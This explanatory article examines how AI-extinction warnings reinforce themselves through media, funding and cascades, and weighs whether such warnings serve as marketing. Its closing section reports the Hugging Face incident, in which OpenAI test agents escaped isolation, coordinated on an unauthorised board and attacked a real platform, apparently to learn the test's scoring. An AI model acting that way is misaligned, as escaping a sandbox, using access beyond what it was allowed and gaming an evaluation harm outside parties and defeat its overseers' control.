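# How warnings about AI danger reinforce themselves among researchers, funders and the press

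## What an alarm feedback loop is

An alarm feedback loop is a process in which a warning brings attention, money or recruits that in turn produce more warnings. Since the 2010s, a growing number of people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) have said publicly that it could soon cause a catastrophe, at worst human extinction. Newspapers report these warnings, politicians respond, and donors and governments pay for research into the danger. Some of the people employed with that money then issue warnings of their own.

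A warning, or alarm, is a public claim that AI may soon cause catastrophe, made to change what others do. Private worry is not a warning, and neither is a risk estimate given in an anonymous survey. Most warnings concern existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. This is separate from present harms, the damage that AI already does, such as biased decisions, fraud, surveillance and lost work.

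Observers who agree that warnings multiply disagree about why. Some see the warnings as advertising, because saying that a product could end the world implies that it is powerful. Others think the danger is real and that people who used to keep quiet about it now speak up. Still others think the warnings are sincere but speed up the race they warn about. A feedback loop can form whether or not AI will in fact cause a catastrophe.

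### The loop, link by link

1. A researcher warns, in a paper, an open letter, an interview or a resignation post.
2. Journalists report the warning and users of social media pass it on, so that it reaches people who would never have opened the paper.
3. The public and officials respond. Voters tell pollsters that they are worried, and legislators hold hearings.
4. Funders, private or public, pay for work on the danger.
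5. The new staff and institutes produce findings, and the more alarming findings become the next warnings.

These links operate at very different speeds. A newspaper can report a warning within hours, while a new institute may need a year or more to hire people and publish. One warning can also prompt another without any new funding. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), one researcher's resignation post became far more explosive when Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, publicly backed it.

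A well-documented case of the whole loop has to come from another field, toxic waste. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) traces the alarm over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old waterway holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 frightening stories in the local newspaper reached a resident, Lois Gibbs, who went door to door and became president of the homeowners' association. That August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, and President Carter soon declared another. Gibbs kept the story in the news, at one point by taking coffins to the state capitol. In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page a leaked study of residents' chromosomes that had not yet been peer reviewed. Congress passed a five-year, $1.6 billion clean-up law the same year, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6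 billion.

According to Kuran and Sunstein, the danger at Love Canal was probably slight. Follow-up studies found no abnormal health trends among residents, and a federal survey of 6,000 samples in 1982 found no evidence of contamination. Yet in 1987 Americans ranked hazardous waste sites first among environmental problems. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because chemists could test the soil at Love Canal and there is no equivalent test for a future extinction. But the 1987 ranking suggests that testing did little to curb alarm even where it was possible.

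The same article includes an example of how alarm and money are linked. Around Christmas the American press runs stories about holiday suicides, although the suicide rate is not unusually high at that time of year. Many of the stories come from suicide hotlines, which raise funds most easily at the end of the tax year. Kuran and Sunstein do not accuse the hotlines of cynicism, and a loop can form without anyone lying. The staff want to save lives, and the money may well save more lives than are lost because of the publicity.

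### What makes a loop grow or die out

The strength of an alarm feedback loop depends on *r*, the average number of further warnings that one warning produces in one full round of the loop. If *r* is 0.5, 100 warnings lead to 50 more, then 25, and so on, for a total of about 200. If *r* is 0.9, the total is about 1,000, but the loop still dies out. If *r* is above 1, each round is larger than the last. At 1.2, the tenth round after the original 100 warnings contains about 620. This growth cannot continue forever, because front pages, donors and willing recruits run out and audiences get bored, all of which pushes *r* back down.

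A warning has to pass every link in the loop to produce new ones, so *r*, the average number of new warnings each warning produces, is the product of the rates at each link. In an invented example, the press covers half of all warnings, one in ten covered warnings leads to a grant, and each grant produces eight more warnings. Then *r* is 0.5 × 0.1 × 8, or 0.4. If the press starts to cover every warning, *r* rises to 0.8, and each round still produces fewer warnings than the last. If funders then double the number of grants as well, *r* rises to 1.6, and each round produces more warnings than the last. This can happen without reporters or funders intending it or noticing it.

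Warnings can also increase without a feedback loop, mainly because AI systems improve. A researcher who sees a system do something she thought was ten years away may raise the alarm even if nobody has done so before her. Axios pointed to such improvements, noting that within a year the most advanced systems had made large leaps in autonomy, hacking ability and the capacity to speed up AI research.

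If outside causes produce *e* warnings each round, and each warning prompts an average of *r* more in the next round, the total per round settles at *e* / (1 − *r*) when *r* is below 1. With ten outside warnings a round, the total is ten if there is no loop (*r* = 0) and twenty if *r* is 0.5. If better AI then doubles *e*, both totals double, to twenty and forty. A graph on which warnings double is therefore no evidence for a feedback loop, since the same graph would appear without one. Showing that a loop exists requires checking whether coverage, money or recruits that came from earlier warnings produced the later ones.

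Some outside causes act on *r* instead. Lichtenberg (2026) argued in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that anger over data centres had prepared the American public for warnings about AI. Polls had shifted to majority opposition to the centres in February and March 2026, and in a later survey 77% of respondents worried about rising electricity rates. This anger has nothing to do with extinction, but it could make the same warning spread further than it would have two years earlier.

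### Information cascades

Most people who hear that AI might kill everyone cannot check the argument, so they look at who else believes it. This is sensible, but it can lead to an information cascade, in which people copy the visible choices of others and stop using their own evidence, so that further agreement no longer adds information. The original model comes from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). One of its examples is a paper under review at a journal. If the referee learns that another journal has already rejected the paper, he leans towards rejection, and his own rejection then influences the referee at the next journal.

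A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and people give their verdicts one at a time. Each person has a private signal, a piece of evidence that is right two times in three. Everyone sees the earlier verdicts but not the earlier signals. If those verdicts and a person's own signal balance out, the person goes with their own signal.

Ann speaks first and has only her signal, so she follows it. Ben can infer her signal from her verdict. If his signal matches hers, he repeats her verdict. If it doesn't, the two signals cancel and he follows his own. Suppose Ann and Ben have both said "dangerous" and Carla's signal is "safe". She counts two signals against one and says "dangerous" too. She would have said so whatever her signal was, so Dev, who speaks next, learns nothing from her verdict. He is in the same position Carla was in and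 makes the same choice, as does everyone after him.

Ann and Ben are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9, and both wrong with probability 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree, their signals cancel, and Carla is in the same position Ann was. Each new pair therefore has a 5/9 chance of starting a cascade, and one in five cascades (1/9 divided by 5/9) settles on the wrong answer. Cascades also start early, since the chance that ten people get through without one is under 2%.

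In a vote, by contrast, if 101 people each reported their own signal, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. The same number of people in a cascade have just as many signals but reveal hardly any of them. Their agreement may therefore reflect the evidence of only two people, even if an observer takes it for 101 independent opinions.

The error rate depends on what undecided people do. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model they toss a coin, which makes Ben's agreement with Ann less informative. With signals of the same accuracy, two in seven cascades then go wrong. More accurate signals lower the error rate under either rule.

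A cascade is also easy to break, because it rests on little evidence. In the example, the odds in favour of the crowd's verdict are only four to one, however long the line. Suppose the crowd has settled on "safe" and a newcomer arrives whose signal is known to be right nine times in ten. She gets a "dangerous" signal and announces that verdict. The odds are now nine to four for "dangerous", so everyone after her will say "dangerous" too, even those who get a "safe" signal.

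Unlike the people in the model, who announce one-word verdicts in turn, real experts publish their reasons and argue, and some know far more than others, all of which helps make their private evidence public. Kuran and Sunstein note that people with a lot of information of their own may not be swayed by a cascade, and that listeners consider who is speaking as well as how many. How closely AI researchers resemble Carla is an empirical question that the model cannot settle.

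### Availability cascades

People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an availability cascade, which builds on this habit, people repeat a claim, the repetition makes it seem more plausible, and so they repeat it more. Kuran and Sunstein, who coined the term, described two motives behind the process. People want to learn from others, as in an information cascade. They also care about their reputations, so they repeat the claim, or at least avoid doubting it aloud, to win approval and avoid censure.

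The two motives reinforce each other. At Love Canal, a resident who privately thought the alarm overdone might have endorsed it to avoid looking callous. A neighbour who didn't know this would count one more believer and become sincerely afraid. Doubt also becomes harder to find. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a sceptical resident who at first can share her misgivings with neighbours and read cautious editorials in the press. Each month she finds fewer of both, until she wonders what everyone else has seen that she missed.

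They call people who try to set off such cascades availability entrepreneurs, and count Gibbs as one. The term does not imply bad faith. They think many, perhaps most, of these campaigners more or less believe what they say, partly because everyone else in their circles believes it.

The label also does not imply that the claim is false. Kuran and Sunstein include the struggle for black civil rights among their examples, and they argue that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. The same process can also hide a serious danger, when the people who mention it look like fanatics. Lichtenberg applied the point to AI, arguing that a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, so the reach of a warning is no evidence for it. That is right about reach, but a cascade can still have some connection with the truth, since four in five were correct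 in the example above. Any evidence a cascade provides is there from the start, and further repetition adds none.

### Preference falsification and preference cascades

Agreement can also spread because people were hiding what they thought. Preference falsification means misrepresenting one's views in public because of social pressure. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) used the idea to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

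In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a public stand and the discomfort of saying something they do not believe. Joining the opposition gets safer as the opposition grows, so each person has a threshold, the size of opposition at which speaking out becomes worthwhile. People who privately dislike the regime more have lower thresholds.

In a hypothetical company, ten employees all think the product is dangerous. One will say so regardless of what the others do. Two will speak once two others have. The remaining seven each need a different number of others to speak first, from three up to nine. Only the first employee speaks, so the staff look content. Then one of the two who were waiting for two others becomes slightly more willing to speak and needs only one. She speaks, the other of the pair follows, and soon all ten have spoken, though nobody's opinion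 of the product has changed. Later commentators call this a preference cascade, a rapid public shift in which each person who speaks makes it safer for others to state a view they already held.

A preference cascade looks much like an information cascade from outside, because in both a few people speak up and then many follow. Their value as evidence is nearly opposite. Carla's verdict, in the information cascade, conceals what she knows, whereas the ten employees in the preference cascade disclose judgements that they had kept to themselves and had formed separately (though colleagues at one firm may not have done so). Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot, which suggests using anonymous surveys to tell the two apart. If surveys taken before the cascade already show the alarm that people later voiced, those people had been falsifying their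 preferences. If the surveys show calm, something changed their minds, which could be copying or new evidence.

### Agenda setting

News coverage may change politics even if it persuades few people that AI is dangerous. Agenda setting is the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important, rather than on their opinions about those issues. An issue's salience is how important people think it is compared with other issues.

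The classic study is McCombs and Shaw's *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates might be saying. They also coded the political news in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts that served the town. The emphasis on issues in major news items correlated at +.967 with the voters' judgements. They quote the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written earlier that the press is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about" even if it often fails to tell them what to think.

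Editors might simply print what readers already care about, which would also produce a correlation. McCombs and Shaw conceded that their correlation did not prove agenda setting, but pointed out that none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill, which makes it hard to believe that they were following its voters. In an alarm feedback loop, agenda setting links the press report to the official response. A legislator may hold a hearing on extinction because constituents keep raising it, and they may raise it because it is in the news, without anyone along the way having decided that the danger is likely. Salience is a ranking of issues, so one issue can rise only if another falls.

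### The main warnings, 2014 to 2026

- July 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, a book arguing that a machine far more intelligent than humans could escape their control and end their future.
- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an open letter that calls on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.
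- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, leaves Google so that he can speak freely about the risk.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, publishes a one-sentence statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among others, that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" ought to matter as much to the world as preventing pandemics or nuclear war.
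- May 2024: Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI and writes that safety has "taken a backseat to shiny products".
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril".
- July 2026: more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies sign an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigns from Anthropic with a post accusing the two companies of "gambling with our lives".

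## The view that warnings advertise AI

Most companies play down the dangers of what they sell, but several AI companies have kept attracting customers and capital while telling the public that their technology could kill everyone. Some critics conclude that the warnings work as advertising.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, named this pattern "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Criti-hype accepts a seller's inflated claims about a technology and turns them into fears. Suppose a start-up claims that its software can read minds. A critic who warns of a world without private thoughts, but never checks whether the software works, is helping the start-up. Vinsel defines criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", as quoted by Richard Seymour in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

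Lawmakers who believe inflated claims may regulate the wrong thing. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on American AI regulation, gives the example of emotion AI, software that supposedly detects people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act focused on mass emotional manipulation, a danger only if the software works. Campaigners had to refocus the law on the harm the software was already doing.

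Vinsel aimed the term largely at outsiders. In a 2024 follow-up, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises, he complained that critical academics would rather study the latest hyped technologies, which few people use yet, than those that already hurt people. The 2026 versions of the argument are about the companies and their staff, who stand to gain if the public believes them.

Seymour was writing about Jacob Coxon's resignation and Evan Hubinger's estimate that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade is above 10%. He does not doubt that both men mean what they say, but he argues that such statements help the industry. A machine that could end humanity sounds worth a huge share of society's money. He writes that "the risk is the justification" for building it, because if careful companies hold back, careless ones will get there first.

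Seymour also argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat does. Researchers may say that a model wants something because this predicts its behaviour, but he thinks people who warn of extinction then treat the figure of speech as a real cause. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) reports Seymour's view that OpenAI had given the agents tools and loosened their restrictions, so they did what the set-up allowed, and that the tale of an escape made them look more powerful. This is the weaker part of his case, because a program can break into a computer without an inner life, and agreeing that the agents wanted nothing would not have made Hugging Face any safer.

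The communication scholar Serazio (2026) summarizes the commercial logic in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He counts the warnings as part of the sales pitch whether or not the speaker intends it. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Ball (2026) says alarmism may be "a kind of salesmanship", though he too thinks Coxon and Hubinger were sincere. On all three accounts, as with the suicide hotlines, an industry can reward and repeat sincere statements that happen to make its product look good.

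A company could gain from a warning about AI if investors pay more for its shares, officials turn to it for advice, or new rules burden its competitors. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists these benefits and adds recruitment, since people like to do work that sounds important. Critics often combine these claims into a single accusation, but each needs its own evidence, and some of the critics want opposite things.

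### Attracting investors

Investors cannot test a system that does not exist yet, so they go by what insiders seem to believe. An insider who says the product frightens him is more convincing than one who boasts about it, because he appears to speak against his own interest. Serazio thinks AI companies depend heavily on such belief, since the technology is enormously expensive and the business model is still speculative.

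Even a real chance of extinction need not deter investors. Suppose they think a company has a 10% chance of building a system worth $2 trillion, so they value it at $200 billion. After hearing warnings from its staff, they raise their estimate to 15%, but also come to believe that such a system, if built, has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The company's value rises to $270 billion (0.15 × 0.9 × $2 trillion). The warnings would lower the company's value only if investors also expected them to lead to rules that cut the $270 billion by more than about a quarter.

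Left-wing critics such as Seymour make this claim most often, though some others on the left disagree. A week before Seymour's article, Garrison Lovely argued in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) that AI does pose existential risks and that managing them means confronting the industry's concentrated power. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticises left-wing writers for treating AI's abilities as marketing and so leaving the debate to the right.

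There are also signs that fear is bad for business. Warnings might well impress venture capitalists but put off everyone else. In August 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised the industry for dwelling on extinction and job losses instead of talking about personal freedom and small businesses, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits* (2026). When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public that autumn, an investment analyst said in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) that misbehaving models gave small investors "every reason to question" whether the company could keep growing.

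### Becoming the expert

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by pointing to future catastrophes, which makes current problems look small, and presenting themselves as the only people able to control what they have built. Bristow and colleagues summarize the message critics hear as "you should be scared out of your mind, and only we can help you".

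His evidence comes from official documents. A 2016 American government report and a 2021 European Commission report discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of that May's extinction statement and seconds later praised the voluntary rules AI companies had designed in the United States. But OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and officials might have rewritten their lists of risks after seeing it, regardless of what executives said. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives agreed on a plan. He thinks they more likely noticed that the story worked and kept telling it.

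In The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, an AI policy scholar at IIT Bombay similarly argues that talk of catastrophic power encourages governments to trust the experts and let the industry regulate itself. In Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball cites the linguist Emily Bender's objection that journalists treat industry insiders as the authorities on AI and put everyone else in a "sceptics box".

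*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, replies that executives probably owe their prominence to the power and money they already had. This seems at least partly right, since a government that wants to know what an unreleased model can do would have to ask the company that owns it even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Warnings might still affect which questions officials ask.

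### Burdening rivals

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules on their industry to suit themselves. David Sacks, an investor who became the White House's AI czar, is the best-known person to accuse Anthropic of it. In May 2025 he called loss of control and mass unemployment legitimate worries but said that Anthropic was exaggerating them and had an agenda. That October he accused it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts. In August 2026 he attacked a proposal for a federal body to test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue driving licences in America. He attributed the proposal partly to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

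Sacks also thinks Anthropic wants to hobble open models, which anyone can download and modify. He argues in *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) that labelling Chinese open models as stolen technology would scare off the American start-ups that build on them. Wilcox adds in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (2026) that Anthropic sells closed models at high prices and so has a reason to cast suspicion on free ones.

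The investor Marc Andreessen offered a more general version of this view in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an old story about Prohibition, in which Baptists campaigned sincerely against alcohol while bootleggers quietly welcomed a ban that would bring them customers. In AI, he said, the Baptists are the sincere campaigners, and the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep out newcomers.

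Such rules can favour large companies without naming them. If a compulsory safety test cost $20 million, Anthropic could have paid for it with less than half a percent of its 2025 revenue, while it might take a small start-up's entire budget. However, a test before release would also delay Anthropic's models, which would hurt a company that stays ahead by releasing quickly. Sacks and Andreessen also have an interest in light regulation, because it suits people who invest in start-ups.

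Kayser-Bril thinks warnings help companies escape binding rules, while Sacks thinks they will burden the industry with too many. Both could be right, Kayser-Bril about Brussels in 2023 and Sacks about Washington in 2026. But their disagreement makes it risky to infer a company's motive from the rules that follow its warnings, because critics have an explanation for either outcome.

### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. The company withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive writing on a large scale. Newspapers reported that the company had built something too dangerous to release, and some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

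OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. It published a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In August, three months before OpenAI released the full model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of it, which they made with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Its research partners had found that readers often thought GPT-2's text was credible and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

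The GPT-2 episode seems to give the advertising view some support. The danger did not materialise that year, the announcement made OpenAI far better known, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. OpenAI gave GPT-2 away free, so the warning cannot have been meant to sell the model, though it may have promoted the company. Nobody outside Microsoft can say how much the episode mattered to the deal, which also secured OpenAI as a customer for Microsoft's cloud computing.

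A false alarm does not prove that the person who raised it was insincere. With GPT-2, OpenAI feared machine-written junk and deception. Later models did produce online "slop", which Ball now counts among the real harms of AI. The GPT-2 warning was also not about extinction, so its failure in 2019 is poor evidence about warnings of extinction.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Seven years later Anthropic, which Amodei had founded with other former OpenAI staff, restricted a model of its own. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too good at finding security holes for general release. About a dozen organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, got access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of unknown flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating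 system known for its security.

Later that month Altman called this "fear-based marketing" on the podcast *Core Memory*. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that he compared it to a company saying it has built a bomb and is about to drop it on you, then offering to sell you a shelter for $100 million, provided it accepts you as a customer. Altman granted that some of the safety concerns were legitimate, but complained that fear is an effective way to justify keeping AI in the hands of a few.

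Sam Altman was in an awkward position to make this accusation against Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* points out that he had signed an extinction warning himself and that the whole industry, including OpenAI, had used such language for years. In late September, according to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI held back a new model of its own after it did badly in safety tests.

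Others objected that nobody could check Anthropic's claims. The technology writer Om Malik (2026), in *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man*, noted that a mythos, in the old Greek sense, is a story people receive without verifying, and thought Anthropic wanted its warnings received the same way. According to Ящик пандоры's *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), an article on a Russian website, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wanted to know how people had checked the reported flaws and how many were false alarms.

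The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own tests that April. Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level hacking exercises 73% of the time. The institute had also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the network had no defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected target.

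These results rule out the crudest version of Altman's charge, that the danger was made up. They do not confirm the count of thousands of flaws or explain why Anthropic chose a launch that also made its product sound exclusive. Someone who thinks the restriction excessive can point out that 22 steps is an advance on 16 but hardly a different kind of capability. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought that Glasswing was needed and that defenders had about six months before open Chinese models caught up.

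On 8 April, the day after the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell called the heads of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America and Wells Fargo to an urgent meeting. The meeting shows that officials took the warning seriously, but it adds little evidence that the warning was accurate, because one day left little time for independent tests. JPMorgan's engineers, who had access to the model, were better placed to judge.

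The American government also placed export controls on Mythos and on a later model, Fable, and lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards. These controls restricted Anthropic itself, even if it had hoped its warnings would lead to rules for its rivals. At about that time, Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported that one security specialist still considered the company's warnings pure hype.

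### Anthropic's revenue

If fear sells AI, Anthropic's revenue might be expected to reflect that. Its revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, to nearly $4.6 billion, before anyone outside the company had heard of Mythos. The Los Angeles Times links the growth to Claude Code, a tool that writes software. The Hindustan Times, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.3 billion. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter.

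Those numbers imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second. Anthropic therefore took in as much revenue in the three months before the Mythos launch as in all of 2025. Quarterly revenue then grew to about two and a half times that level in the quarter of the launch, which someone who believes in fear-based marketing could cite as evidence. But growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, when the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation had put AI catastrophe on front pages around the world. Thezvi blames the slowdown mainly on disappointing models and stronger competition.

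So revenue does not simply rise and fall with alarm, but the figures establish little else. Nobody knows what Anthropic would have earned without its warnings. Only about a dozen organisations had Mythos at first, and the totals do not separate what they paid from what programmers paid for Claude Code. A company might also attract customers by being careful rather than by frightening them. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's view that businesses want models they can control and understand, and that safety work therefore leads to sales.

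The claim about investors concerns the share price more than sales. Semafor reported that a funding round in December 2025 valued Anthropic at $300 billion, about 65 times its revenue for that year. When the company listed its shares in November 2026, Wilcox put its value at roughly $1.5 trillion, or about 40 times its revenue over the preceding twelve months. After a year of exceptionally loud warnings, investors were paying less for each dollar of sales, which is the opposite of what one would expect if alarm inflated the price. However, the ratio usually falls as a fast-growing company gets bigger, and it might have fallen further without the warnings.

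### Replies to the advertising view

Coxon had insisted that his warning was no marketing stunt. Serazio answered that a statement can be both alarmist and advertising, because the risks and the stock-market riches can both be real. He thereby concedes the most important point, that a profit motive does not make a claim false. It is a reason to check the claim, as a buyer would check what a burglar-alarm salesman says about local crime. The term criti-hype by definition applies only to inflated claims, so anyone who uses it for a warning needs separate evidence that the danger is exaggerated.

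Another reply is that people warned of extinction when there was nothing to sell. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, O'Connell (2026) describes spending months with such people, whose figurehead was Nick Bostrom, over a decade ago, when AI was still an abstract idea to most of the public. He did not believe them, but he did not think they were trying to sell anything. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) reports that Elon Musk, who both warned about AI and built it, gave $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, two years before critics first called his warnings a business tactic. Geoffrey Hinton gave up his job at Google to speak about the dangers of AI.

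Campaigners who warn about AI do sometimes have connections with the companies, however. The pro-Sacks newsletter writer amuseonx, in *Follow the Power*, points to Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. A fund associated with him recommended $516,000 in 2025 for Encode AI, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. People at both organisations shared Coxon's post within minutes. Amuseonx admits that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. Tallinn had also been funding work on extinction risk for years before Anthropic existed, which suggests that he was worried about AI before he invested in the company.

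Companies have also made commercial sacrifices. In 2026 some paused training or shelved models, and Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the open market. Earlier that year, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the resulting dispute with the Pentagon stalled a $200 million contract. That dispute concerned human misuse of AI, so it is stronger evidence that Anthropic will give up business for its principles than that it believes AI could cause human extinction.

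### Telling marketing from caution

A public warning is weak evidence of sincerity because a worried company and a cynical one would both issue it. If 90% of worried companies and 60% of cynical ones would warn, an observer who starts with even odds should become only 60% confident that a company that warns is sincere. If the company also scraps a finished, profitable model, which 30% of worried companies and 3% of cynical ones would do, that confidence should rise to about 94%. The numbers are invented, but they show why an expensive act should count for more than any number of interviews. A restricted launch like that of Mythos is stronger evidence than a warning but weaker than scrapping a model, since it costs some sales but gains publicity.

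According to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. A critic can fairly ask whether a company that believed its own warnings would stop at 6%. Anthropic could answer that much of its safety work needs people more than computers, and the figure alone can't show whether the company believes its warnings.

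It would also help to compare what a company tells different audiences, and Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale shows what it tells investors. Journalists made much of the space given to risks, which took up 80 of 261 pages in the leaked version, compared with 38 of 277 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX. But Jay Ritter, an expert on share listings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Leaving one out invites lawsuits, so the page count reflects legal advice as well as belief. Thezvi read the published text closely and found that it mentioned extinction only briefly and played the danger down, although the prospectus was Anthropic's best opportunity to stress the danger if it thought that doom impressed investors.

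Internal documents would be more revealing. Emails in which executives dismissed a danger they advertised would show that they were insincere, and emails in which they argued for delay at the expense of revenue would be strong evidence that they were sincere. Outsiders rarely see such emails unless a court orders a company to hand them over. Independent tests like the UK institute's are easier to get, but they only show whether a model can do what its maker claims. Regulators could learn something about motive by asking a company that calls for new rules to accept them first, at its own expense, while its competitors remain exempt.

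## The view that warnings spread because the danger is real

Many of the people who warn about AI danger explain the increase in warnings more simply. They say that AI systems have begun to do things researchers feared, and that researchers who used to share their fears only with colleagues now share them publicly. If they are right, the earlier scarcity of public warnings needs more explanation than the recent increase.

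### The Hugging Face incident

The main evidence for this view is the attack on Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could hack. Between 11 and 13 July the agents got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face's real systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI realized only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

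OpenAI published its account on 26 August with partial outside analyses by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, according to *AI 183 Pre Post Mortem*, a blog post from the next day. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly seeking information about how the test's scoring program worked.

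Writers on AI risk had predicted something like this for years. They argued that a capable system with almost any goal may break rules because doing so helps it reach that goal. The sceptics' answer, that this happened only in contrived experiments, became much weaker in July. *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls an older objection, that AI would be dangerous only if companies could "magically" get billions of dollars' worth of computing power, which they have since obtained by ordinary means.

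The incident frightened employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They met to discuss what to do, and many agreed that they were building AI too fast, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which cites nine people. An investor who knows many of the employees said that researchers who prided themselves on being even-handed were "now sounding terrified". By the end of the month, more than 1,000 staff had signed the open letter asking for a way to slow AI development.

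The technology newsletter Stratechery called the takeaways from the incident "more encouraging than people realize". One could argue, for instance, that the agents were chasing a test score rather than power, and that people found out within days. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, another blog post, instead takes the discovery as a reason for worry, arguing that it was lucky the agents hit an outside company because otherwise nobody would have learned about the failures inside OpenAI. The number of publicly known incidents may therefore be a poor guide to how many occur.

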